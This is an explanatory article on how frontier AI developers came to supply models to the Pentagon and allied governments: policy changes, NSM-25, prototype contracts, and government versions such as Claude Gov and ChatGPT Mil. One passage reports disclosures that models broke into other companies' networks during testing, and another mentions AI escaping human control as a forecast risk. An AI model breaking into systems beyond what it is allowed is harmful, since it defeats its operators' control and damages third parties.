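# National security partnerships between frontier AI companies and governments since 2024

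## How AI companies came to work with security agencies

Since 2024, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models have begun supplying them to armed forces and intelligence agencies. In the United States, these companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their largest security customer is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The Pentagon signed contracts with several leading developers in 2025. Until shortly before then, some of these companies had barred military uses of their models or promised not to build weapons.

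### What the companies sell

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) defines it for government purposes as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", as judged by public benchmarks or similar tests. Most frontier models are, or grew out of, large language models, which developers train on huge quantities of text until they can produce fluent replies to almost any request. The same model can translate a letter, summarize a thousand-page file and write computer code, so an army may want one even though it wasn't designed for military use. Its replies can also sound confident but be wrong, a fault that engineers call hallucination.

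Training a model produces a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so most frontier AI companies guard the weights and sell access to the model instead. Customers send requests to servers operated by the company or a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, and the servers send back replies. Meta, by contrast, let the public download the weights of its Llama models. When the federal purchasing agency GSA (2025) made Llama easier for agencies to obtain, it pointed out that users of such open-weight models keep full control over how and where they process their data. The developer, however, cannot see what those users do.

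Customers accept a usage policy, the company's written rules on what they may do with its models. Under the contract, the company can warn customers who break the rules or cut them off. The product is also meant to refuse some requests, such as a member of the public asking for help making a nerve agent, either because the developer trained the model to decline or because a separate filter blocks the request. These refusals can get in the way of government work, since an analyst who studies a foreign weapons program may have good reason to ask questions that developers want the public version to refuse.

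Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Governments classify information whose disclosure would damage national security, which the United States grades as confidential, secret or top secret. They keep it on networks that have no ordinary connection to the public internet and are open only to people with the right clearance, so an official cannot paste a secret cable into ChatGPT. Someone has to install the model on servers inside the classified network, and the government must first accredit the system, or formally approve it for data of a given sensitivity. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) described this as a general requirement for contractors that provide software for high-security work. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by impact level, with level 5 for sensitive but unclassified data and level 6 for secret data.

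### The agencies, Congress and the courts

The American security agencies belong to the executive branch, under the president. The Pentagon runs the armed forces. A Director of National Intelligence coordinates the 18 elements of the intelligence community, which include the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own secret systems) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. Some of these elements, including the National Security Agency, are also part of the Pentagon. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Department of Homeland Security work mostly inside the country, and the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear weapons and the national laboratories. The National Security Council, a White House body, settles policy among all these agencies.

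Congress and the courts take no part when an agency and an AI company negotiate a contract. Congress passes the laws and approves funding, and its armed services and intelligence committees can question officials, but it does not run the agencies and depends on them for much of what it knows about classified work. Judges can act only when somebody brings a case, and a person who never learns that an agency ran their messages through a model is unlikely to bring one.

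### From restriction to partnership

The companies' limits on military work go back to a 2018 employee protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon program for which the company had developed AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April, and dozens resigned in May (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google responded in June with its *AI Principles*, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons.

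Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI had a broader rule. Its usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare". The company made the change without announcing it, as part of a larger rewrite that sorted the rules into three lists, according to Bai's *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (2024). Customers still could not use the service to harm people or to develop or use weapons.

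OpenAI first said the rewrite was meant to make the rules clearer, since broad principles such as "Don't harm others" would be easier to remember and apply. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, would not tell The Intercept whether the harm rule covered all military use. Felix later said in an email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old wording had hindered discussions about such work.

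Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, objected that the new text replaced safety with legality, since much weapons development and warfare is legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the narrower wording let OpenAI support military operations as long as its models weren't used for weapons development in a strict sense. She considered that distinction disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems around it. Judging by custom versions of ChatGPT, some military personnel already appeared to be using it to speed up paperwork.

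Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that OpenAI was seeking military customers by October 2024. A week later, in *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security*, OpenAI (2024) argued that democracies should lead in AI and that, with proper safeguards, the technology could help them protect people, deter adversaries and even prevent conflict. It proposed mild uses, such as logistics, translation, summaries and the study of civilian harm. It kept its bans on harming people, destroying property and developing weapons, and promised that two internal teams would review each proposed use.

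Anthropic came to work with security agencies by making exceptions to its usage policy. In June 2024, it announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that its contracts with selected agencies would permit legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, exposing covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. These agencies were still barred from using Claude for disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The company's general policy came to include a clause that lets it tailor restrictions for a government customer if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a commentary on the terms, points out that the public cannot find out which exceptions the company has granted.

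On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced with Amazon Web Services that US intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside software from Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. The system had level 6 accreditation, and Palantir described itself as the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments. The companies said the models would process large amounts of data quickly, find patterns, review documents and help officials decide under time pressure, while leaving the decisions to them. The only measured result in the announcement came from an American insurer, which had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. This commercial result doesn't show how well the models would analyze intelligence, where the sources may be trying to deceive the reader.

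Meta opened Llama to American security agencies in the same month. Llama's published terms had prohibited its use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as quoted by TweakTown. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, did not mention that clause in his announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). He named 14 partners, from Amazon and Microsoft to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents for technicians. Scale AI was adapting it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities, and *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* identified this version as Defense Llama.

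Clegg's main argument, which concerned China, was that one open model was likely to become the world's standard, as the Linux operating system had, and that it was better for democracies if that model was American. This is a stronger reason to publish good models than to have soldiers and spies use them. To support military and intelligence use, Clegg pointed to practical gains in logistics, cyber defense and the tracking of terrorist finance.

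On December 4, 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defenses against drones. According to Anduril and OpenAI's *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies would train models on Anduril's records of drone threats to pull together urgent data and help operators detect, assess and respond to attacks. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push yet into defense. The companies gave competition with China as their reason, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added the protection of American military personnel. Neither company explained in the announcement how the work fitted OpenAI's rules, whose ban on destroying property, read literally, would cover shooting down a drone. Eleven months earlier, Suchman had foreseen a very similar arrangement.

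Google came last, publishing new principles on February 4, 2025 that omitted its old promises on weapons and surveillance. When AFP asked about the omission, a spokesperson pointed to a company blog post that did not mention it (Fortune, 2025). The post, Google's *Responsible AI*, gave two reasons for new principles: AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology, and countries were competing to lead in it. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies should work on AI that "supports national security" with governments that share their values. In place of the old promises, Google promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weigh whether the benefits of each piece of work substantially outweigh the risks. A letter to Google from Senator Markey's office complained that the post's closest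 acknowledgment of the change was a vague commitment to develop AI responsibly.

The companies gave very similar public reasons for working with security agencies, nearly always including competition with China or the need for democracies to lead. None gave revenue as a motive, though The Intercept had described Pentagon work as extremely lucrative, and their statements do not show how much revenue mattered. It is clearer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each replaced some flat prohibition with case-by-case judgments that the company itself would make. The Pentagon later contested the companies' control over those judgments. In 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on two limits, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

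### National Security Memorandum 25

On October 24, 2024, while the companies were loosening their rules, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which set rules for the agencies. It said that recent advances in AI had happened mostly outside government, so agencies would have to work with industry or the country would risk losing ground to its competitors.

Much of the memorandum was about buying and installing AI faster. Biden gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to form a working group on procurement. Within 210 days the group was to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules that would speed up acquisition and let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. Agencies were to approve AI for national security systems faster and share general-purpose models where the law allowed. Biden also made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian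 body in the Commerce Department, the main contact for developers willing to let the government test their models before release.

The limits were in a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, which the archive AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) reproduces. It prohibited agencies from using AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights, such as free speech;
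- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people over characteristics such as race, sex, disability or religion;
- infer someone's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting government staff;
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics, among other traits, from biometric data alone;
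- estimate collateral damage or casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- issue intelligence reports that rest solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

The list was weaker than it looked. Two items forbade only what was already unlawful. The rules on casualty estimates and intelligence reports set conditions under which an agency could proceed. The bans on immigration decisions and on removing the human from nuclear decisions had no exceptions, but *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) notes that the nuclear ban restated a position the administration already held. On autonomous weapons, the Framework only referred to an existing Pentagon directive.

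A second tier of "high-impact" uses was legal but subject to requirements. It covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision with serious risks to safety or rights, such as real-time biometric tracking or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before such a use, an agency had to write a risk assessment and test the system in realistic conditions, and it could proceed only if the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. It also had to train operators and keep monitoring the system. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these requirements, but not the prohibitions, for up to a year and could renew the waiver.

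Nearly all the checking was to happen inside the executive branch. Agencies sent their yearly inventories of high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser and had to report each waiver to the adviser within three days. A system's independent reviewer could be another official at the same agency. Outsiders would see less. The public would get the number of waivers, and details would go into the reports that agencies' privacy officers already had to send Congress under a 2007 law. Biden's memorandum also stated, as such documents usually do, that it gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

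On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced President Biden's memorandum. The White House said the old memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption", as quoted in Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

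By mid-2026, both the companies and the White House had rewritten the limits they set in 2024 or earlier, without needing anyone else's consent. It is still unclear who will get the most capable AI, now that security agencies are among the developers' customers and may want models, or versions of models, that the public does not have. It is also unclear who can check what the agencies do with it. OpenAI wrote in its 2026 principles for national security work that it is neither elected nor a government oversight body. It has also warned, as a supplier of these systems, that review becomes nearly impossible when small teams with paper-era methods face systems running at machine speed.

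## What the contracts buy

The Pentagon signed four separate agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with OpenAI in mid-June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in July. The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces. According to CDAO (2025), the companies would help it develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model works through a task of many steps and operates other software along the way.

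The four agreements paid for prototypes and the time of the people who could build them. Military staff who only wanted a chatbot had other ways to get one. CDAO was already offering commercial models to several headquarters through an Army service that ran on software from the contractor Ask Sage. It had also built models into data platforms such as the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting.

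### The prototype agreement

Ordinary federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers competition, accounting, audits and much else. The Pentagon bought this work through prototype other transaction agreements instead. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as flexible but legally binding, and free of some of the regulations that govern traditional contracts. The agency and the company negotiate most of the terms themselves. Under all four agreements, the Pentagon pays a fixed amount for agreed work and does not reimburse costs. This suits software companies that sell mainly to private customers and don't keep their books the way an arms manufacturer does.

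Congress has attached conditions to this freedom. An agreement can qualify if a "nontraditional" defense contractor takes a significant part in the work. HigherGov, a commercial database that copies federal procurement records, lists all four agreements on that ground. Nontraditional status depends mainly on whether a company has recently held Pentagon contracts under the full federal accounting standards, so a company as large as Google can qualify despite its earlier work on Project Maven.

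The law also lets the Pentagon order full production from the holder of a prototype agreement without another competition, provided the company won the agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds. HigherGov lists all four awards as competed. A small prototype agreement may therefore be worth having because it could lead to a much larger order.

Outsiders see less of these agreements than of ordinary contracts. According to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, they do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending website, because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. An older procurement database listed them and let anyone search anonymously. In late February 2026, the government began redirecting visitors from that database to another site, where they need an account to see such records.

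### Ceilings and commitments

The $200 million that news reports usually gave as the size of each contract is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon can spend under the agreement. The amount it has legally committed, or "obligated", is far smaller. *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (Department of War, 2025) lists three awards of $200,000,000 each, with $1,999,998, or about one percent, obligated on each at signing. The Pentagon had obligated the same sum to OpenAI a month earlier.

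The July notice names Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, but not xAI. CDAO announced xAI's award on the same day, and the other three developers each have an agreement in their own name, so AIQ Phase almost certainly holds xAI's. A search of the official notices for "xAI" would miss it.

By March 31, 2026, according to HigherGov, the Pentagon had obligated $1,999,999 to OpenAI, one dollar more than at signing, and had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027. OpenAI had agreed a month earlier to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, but this expansion of the deal, the largest known, had hardly changed its recorded value. The money for classified work may come from other agreements or from budgets that aren't public. The HigherGov records for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase date from August 2025, so they don't include any later payments.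 They list an end date of July 2027, a year later than the Pentagon had estimated. Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years.

In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's operations in computer networks, committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for a year of what HigherGov lists as "AI platform training". That is about 75 percent more than OpenAI had received in commitments under its $200 million award. Poulson called the Cyber Command commitment the company's largest publicly recorded federal payout, and found that almost nobody had noticed it.

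Even the full $200 million would be a small sum for a frontier AI company. Spread over two years, it comes to $25 million a quarter, about 0.15 percent of the $17 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. This comparison is hypothetical, since the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic by then. In the third quarter of 2025, when the agreement was new, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, and $25 million would have been about 1.8 percent of it. If the Pentagon paid only the $2 million it had committed, spread over the same two years, the share that quarter would have been below 0.02 percent.

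Direct revenue from these awards is therefore unlikely to be the main tie between the companies and the Pentagon. But the calculation leaves out later contracts. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, excluding Anthropic, for work on classified networks (DefenseScoop (2026), *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*). Outsiders cannot add those agreements to the total. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had given "virtually no details" of the contracts (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*).

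It also leaves out sales through other contractors. When an agency uses Claude inside Palantir's software, it may pay Palantir, and the public record of that payment doesn't necessarily show what Anthropic receives. OpenAI has a similarly indirect role in a Pentagon contest, with a $100 million prize, to develop drone swarms that obey spoken orders. A team led by the company Applied Intuition would use OpenAI's models to turn voice commands into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. xAI was due to compete separately.

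Revenue also doesn't capture the value of being on good terms with the government. Some developers have given their products to civilian agencies for almost nothing. xAI offered its Grok models to federal agencies for $0.42 per organization (GSA, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI dropped a license fee that is normally $15 per user per month and halved its usage charges for federal, state, local and tribal governments, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). These companies presumably expect some other return. They may hope that officials who get used to a product will pay for it later, or that the government will favor a helpful supplier when it writes rules for AI.

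### What the companies owe

OpenAI and the Pentagon described the same work differently. OpenAI (2025) presented the agreement as a way to improve administration, including health care for service members and their families, data on military purchasing, and cyber defense. It said every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. The Pentagon's award notice referred to national security challenges in "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the office work of a large organization.

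Anthropic said it would look for the places where AI could help most and then build prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, more specialized set of data, which changes the model's weights. Google's share included specialized chips for training AI, software for building agents, and computing infrastructure in the contiguous United States, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

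The most detailed information comes from more than 400 pages of contract documents that the Pentagon released after The Intercept sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the original 2025 agreements and several later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. This wording is broad enough to cover almost anything a military does, including the administrative work that OpenAI had emphasized.

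The companies owe the Pentagon information as well as software. All four agreements contain a section on sharing information in both directions. The companies may receive test questions for military uses of AI, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. They also comment on its strategy, a role Google's agreement makes explicit by requiring the company to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI". The companies therefore help the Pentagon decide what it needs, and learn about those needs before competitors outside the arrangement do.

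Some of the work is advice and training. Engineers and policy specialists from all four companies are to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants work through an imagined crisis. Google is to run seminars on responsible AI and brief the Pentagon on the AI methods of America's adversaries, in both classified and unclassified settings. The Pentagon hoped this contact would lead the companies to keep improving their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

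Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of data and machine learning, told The Intercept that the papers seemed to be the first to state explicitly how extensive the collaboration was. She described engineers working in lockstep with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The passages The Intercept quotes don't fully support that description, because "autonomous systems" could mean armed drones, unarmed vehicles or software agents. Her claim that the companies have worked more closely with the Pentagon than their public statements suggested is better supported.

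#### Forecasting the risks of their own products

The companies must also provide the Pentagon with "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which their staff try to predict what dangers the next models or features might bring and how an adversary could exploit them. According to the contracts, the Pentagon is buying this from the developers because they can see what is coming next in the technology, and it wants to avoid "strategic surprise". Anthropic had publicly mentioned its risk forecasting in 2025, presenting it as a way to anticipate hostile uses of AI.

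Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticized OpenAI's change of policy in 2024 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products. She says the forecasts published so far contain little evidence and focus on dangers that suit the companies, such as an arms race or AI escaping human control. Talk of an arms race, for instance, is also an argument for buying more AI. She wants the public to rely on independent assessments. She also points to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and questions whether such developers are fit to help design safeguards.

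Those disclosures also support the Pentagon's reasoning to some extent. The companies knew about the break-ins because they had run the tests, and a developer will usually learn of a new model's faults before anyone outside does, so it makes sense to ask for its forecast. Relying on the forecast alone would be unwise, though, because the company profits if the Pentagon concludes that the next model is safe enough to buy. The Intercept's account does not make clear whether anyone independent has to check the forecasts.

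#### Engineers in the commands

A later amendment, dated February 27, 2026, extended OpenAI's agreement to classified networks and provided for the company's engineers to work inside the military, helping government employees install and use the system. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region such as the Middle East or in a field such as cyber operations. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes them as engineers with security clearances who would help the government.

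Company engineers who work alongside the users will see problems that never reach the company's offices, and might notice a use that breaks the company's rules. But they are also there to make the system work for the customer, and they cannot freely report classified information to colleagues without clearance. How much they restrain the military will depend on what they are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

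#### What the government blacked out

The released papers are least informative about the most recent work. As the project grew, the Pentagon added to what it was buying, and the government redacted the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment, so readers can tell that the parties agreed on something about oversight but not who oversees whom.

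The papers on Google and xAI that The Intercept received contain no such section. This is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks. The status of some OpenAI papers is also disputed. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, but the Pentagon and OpenAI later said one version, which called for models with "minimal refusal rates", was a draft (The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026)).

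### Who owns the results

Under ordinary procurement rules, the government gets broad rights to software it pays a company to develop. When it buys an existing commercial product, it usually gets the same license as other customers. A prototype agreement leaves these rights open to negotiation. The subtitle of Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) calls the Pentagon's strategies for acquiring such rights in AI systems "conflicted".

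The developer probably keeps ownership of its general model, which it sells to millions of other customers, and the Pentagon probably keeps ownership of its own data, since both have strong reasons to do so. Ownership is less clear for a model fine-tuned on that data, which combines the two, and for an agent that a company's engineers have built around a military task, which combines them more loosely. Neither CDAO nor the companies mentioned ownership when they announced the awards, and The Intercept does not report the contracts' ownership terms.

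The terms matter most if the parties fall out. If the Pentagon has a lasting right to run the fine-tuned weights on its own computers, it can continue without the developer, at least until the model is out of date. With only a right of access, it may lose the prototype along with the supplier and have to repeat the work with another company's model. The developer worries that broad government rights could put its most valuable asset on machines it does not control. Any clause allowing the companies to learn from military data would matter just as much, because what they learn could end up in products for other customers.

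### Executives in uniform

The companies also have personal ties to the armed forces outside these contracts. On June 13, 2025, three days before OpenAI announced its award, the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, who was by then advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab; and Andrew Bosworth and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir. They serve part-time as senior technology advisers in a unit called Detachment 201, or the Executive Innovation Corps.

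Armies have long made doctors and lawyers officers on entry because they need their skills. The executives' employers, however, were selling to the Pentagon or hoped to. The Army said the executives would not work on projects involving their own companies or pass information to those companies. Such a rule can keep an executive out of a particular purchase, but it is less able to stop executives from using what they learned about the Army's problems during weeks of advising it. Their advice may also favor the kind of technology their industry sells, even when no particular company stands to gain.

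Former officials have also moved from government to AI companies. Paul Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, was on OpenAI's board when Cyber Command signed its $3.5 million agreement with the company. Poulson asked OpenAI what it had done to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest, and the company did not reply. There is no public evidence that Nakasone influenced the award, but the agreement attracted so little notice that few people knew enough to ask.

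### Britain and France

Britain has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (December 2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, signed each one for Britain, and most of the content is civilian. Anthropic and the government agreed to explore how Claude could improve public services. Google DeepMind promised British scientists early access to some of its research tools. The OpenAI memorandum is most like the American agreements because it lists defense and security, along with justice and education, among the areas where the government might use the company's models. All three companies also agreed to work with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

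None of these memoranda is legally binding. They do not oblige the government to buy anything, and a company could withdraw without breaching a contract. A British ministry that wants to use a model needs a separate purchase contract, which would contain any enforceable terms on price, data and permitted uses. The government published the full text of each memorandum, which makes them easier for outsiders to examine than the American agreements. Critics who called the OpenAI memorandum vague could read it immediately, without suing for a copy.

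In January 2026, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that develops large language models and publishes the weights of many of them. The agreement gives the armed services, and several public research bodies attached to the ministry, access to Mistral's models, software and services. Under French procurement law, a framework agreement is a binding contract that fixes the terms for later orders, so it commits Mistral more firmly than a memorandum would. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement.

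The ministry stressed that the models would run on infrastructure under French control. This addresses the risk that a foreign company or its government could cut off the service, which the Pentagon does not face with its American suppliers. Running the models this way also reduces what Mistral can see of their use, so the company may find it hard to check whether the armed forces keep to any limits it has set. The public can't tell whether such limits exist, because the ministry announced the agreement without publishing its text. The ministry did not publish the price either.

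## Government versions of commercial models

Most of the models that security agencies receive under these contracts began as commercial products. A government version may be the public model running on different servers, or a retrained model that gives different answers. Anyone can test how the public version of Claude or ChatGPT responds to a dangerous request, but the results reveal little about how a retrained model would respond. The companies often don't make clear which kind they are supplying.

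### Ways to adapt a model

The simplest change is to where the model runs. The company or a cloud provider copies the weights onto servers that the government has accredited, and the government controls who can log in and where the data stays. Because the weights are identical, the model should respond to a request much as the public version would. The product may still be less useful, because software that a chatbot relies on, such as web search and document storage, may be missing from the government's servers. The government's copy also doesn't improve when the public version does, because someone has to install each new model, often after the government has approved it.

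A company can also relax its usage policy for a government customer, as Anthropic did in 2024 for foreign intelligence analysis. This does not change the model's behavior, so a model trained to decline questions about nerve agents will keep declining them even after the contract allows an analyst to ask.

Filters, which are usually smaller AI models that check requests and replies, are easier to adjust. The company can make a filter less sensitive for one customer, or switch it off, without changing the main model's weights, and can reverse the adjustment just as easily.

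Further training changes a model's weights. Engineers might fine-tune a model on intelligence reports so that it learns their format and abbreviations, or on text in a dialect that is rare online. This can have side effects, because the same weights produce all of the model's behavior. Training on military documents could make the model more willing to help with unrelated requests, so a careful developer repeats its safety tests afterward.

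Developers can also reduce refusals directly, by rewarding the model in training for answering questions that the public version declines. The effect is hard to limit to the right questions and people. An analyst's question about how to make a nerve agent may look just like a terrorist's, and the model can't verify who is asking, so retraining makes it more permissive toward everyone with access. To undo the change, the company has to replace the weights or add new filters.

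### What each company says it changed

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov on January 28, 2025. It differed from the company's ordinary business product mainly in where it ran. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), agencies could install it in their own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud and manage security and privacy themselves. It used GPT-4o, which the public could already use, and OpenAI's usual usage policies applied. The company did not mention any change to filters or refusals, and there probably wasn't one. It also did not say whether it could still see how agencies used the model. If it couldn't, it would have had to rely on Microsoft or the agencies to notice violations.

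Gemini for Government is also mostly a package of hosting, tools and promises about data. When the Pentagon adopted it in December 2025, Google Cloud (2025) emphasized that it would run at impact level 5, for sensitive but unclassified data. Google's examples were office tasks, such as bringing in new staff and speeding up contracting. The product can also check its answers against Google Search, which dramatically reduces the risk of hallucination, according to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). A search is much less likely to catch a mistake in the summary of an internal memo than a mistake about a public fact. Google's description gives no sign that the company retrained Gemini or changed what it refuses.

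Google promised that Pentagon data would never train its "public models", and OpenAI made the same promise about its "public or commercial models". Neither promise covers a model that the company builds only for the government. Google Cloud has said more broadly elsewhere that it does not train its foundational models on customer data. The narrower wording may be intentional, since an agency that pays a company to fine-tune a model on its documents wants the company to train on them.

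ChatGPT Mil, the version OpenAI made for the Pentagon in 2026, is harder to classify. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defense official described it as "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". The official was explaining why sensitive data could not go on the commercial service, so the remark probably refers to separate servers rather than different model weights. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) refers to safeguards in the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses". This could mean that OpenAI had loosened the safeguards to avoid blocking lawful requests, or only that its terms allow any lawful use. The company did not mention its usage policies, which it had explicitly applied to ChatGPT Gov a year earlier.

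Elon Musk's company xAI has offered the government both ordinary and custom models. In July 2025, xAI (2025) announced that government customers could use Grok 4, then its newest commercial model, and that "specific customers" could get custom models for national security. That December, xAI promised Pentagon users real-time information from X, Musk's social network, and a family of "government-optimized" models for classified work (*Supporting the DOW's mission with AI*, 2025). The company did not explain what it had optimized, and neither announcement mentions refusals or safeguards.

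When Grok for Government reached Pentagon staff in August 2026, its supplier was called Starshield AI. The Department of War advertised a choice of faster or more thorough reasoning, along with customizable workspaces and reusable "playbooks" that store an office's know-how. The department did not mention the information from X, so it is unclear whether users received it.

Anthropic is more open about having changed the model itself. In June 2025 it introduced Claude Gov, a set of custom models for agencies doing classified work, some of which were already using them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defense documents, important languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with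 national security focus* (2025) cited a person familiar with the product who said the models could run in top-secret environments.

Fewer refusals of this kind could be fairly harmless. The public version of a model might decline to summarize a file marked "secret" because the file looks like a leak, which would make the model useless to an office where every file is marked that way. But Anthropic did not explain how it reduced refusals, by how much, or whether the change extends to dangerous subjects. It said Claude Gov had gone through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, but it did not publish the results alongside the announcement. The same tests can produce different results for different models, and outside researchers can't run their own tests on Claude Gov because only agencies working in classified environments have access to it.

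### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon employees who use a government version do so through GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified work. It opened on December 9, 2025, with Gemini for Government as its only product. About 3 million people are eligible, including service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that workers saw a pop-up on their computers on the first day with the words "I want YOU to use AI", and that the launch surprised some of them.

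On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to its enterprise generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini. Officials had also planned to add Claude, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use prevented this, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). With several suppliers, the Pentagon depends less on any one of them, and staff can choose a model to suit the task. One defense official told Nextgov/FCW that Gemini was good for searching and ChatGPT for working with text.

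The Pentagon intends the site for paperwork. An OpenAI official suggested that supply officers could use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile maintenance updates and draft transport requests. Both OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the site's models for combat. OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. These positions do not prohibit combat use, and the Pentagon was testing other tools for combat. Planning and logistics also support combat, even when the documents are unclassified.

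#### How much people use it

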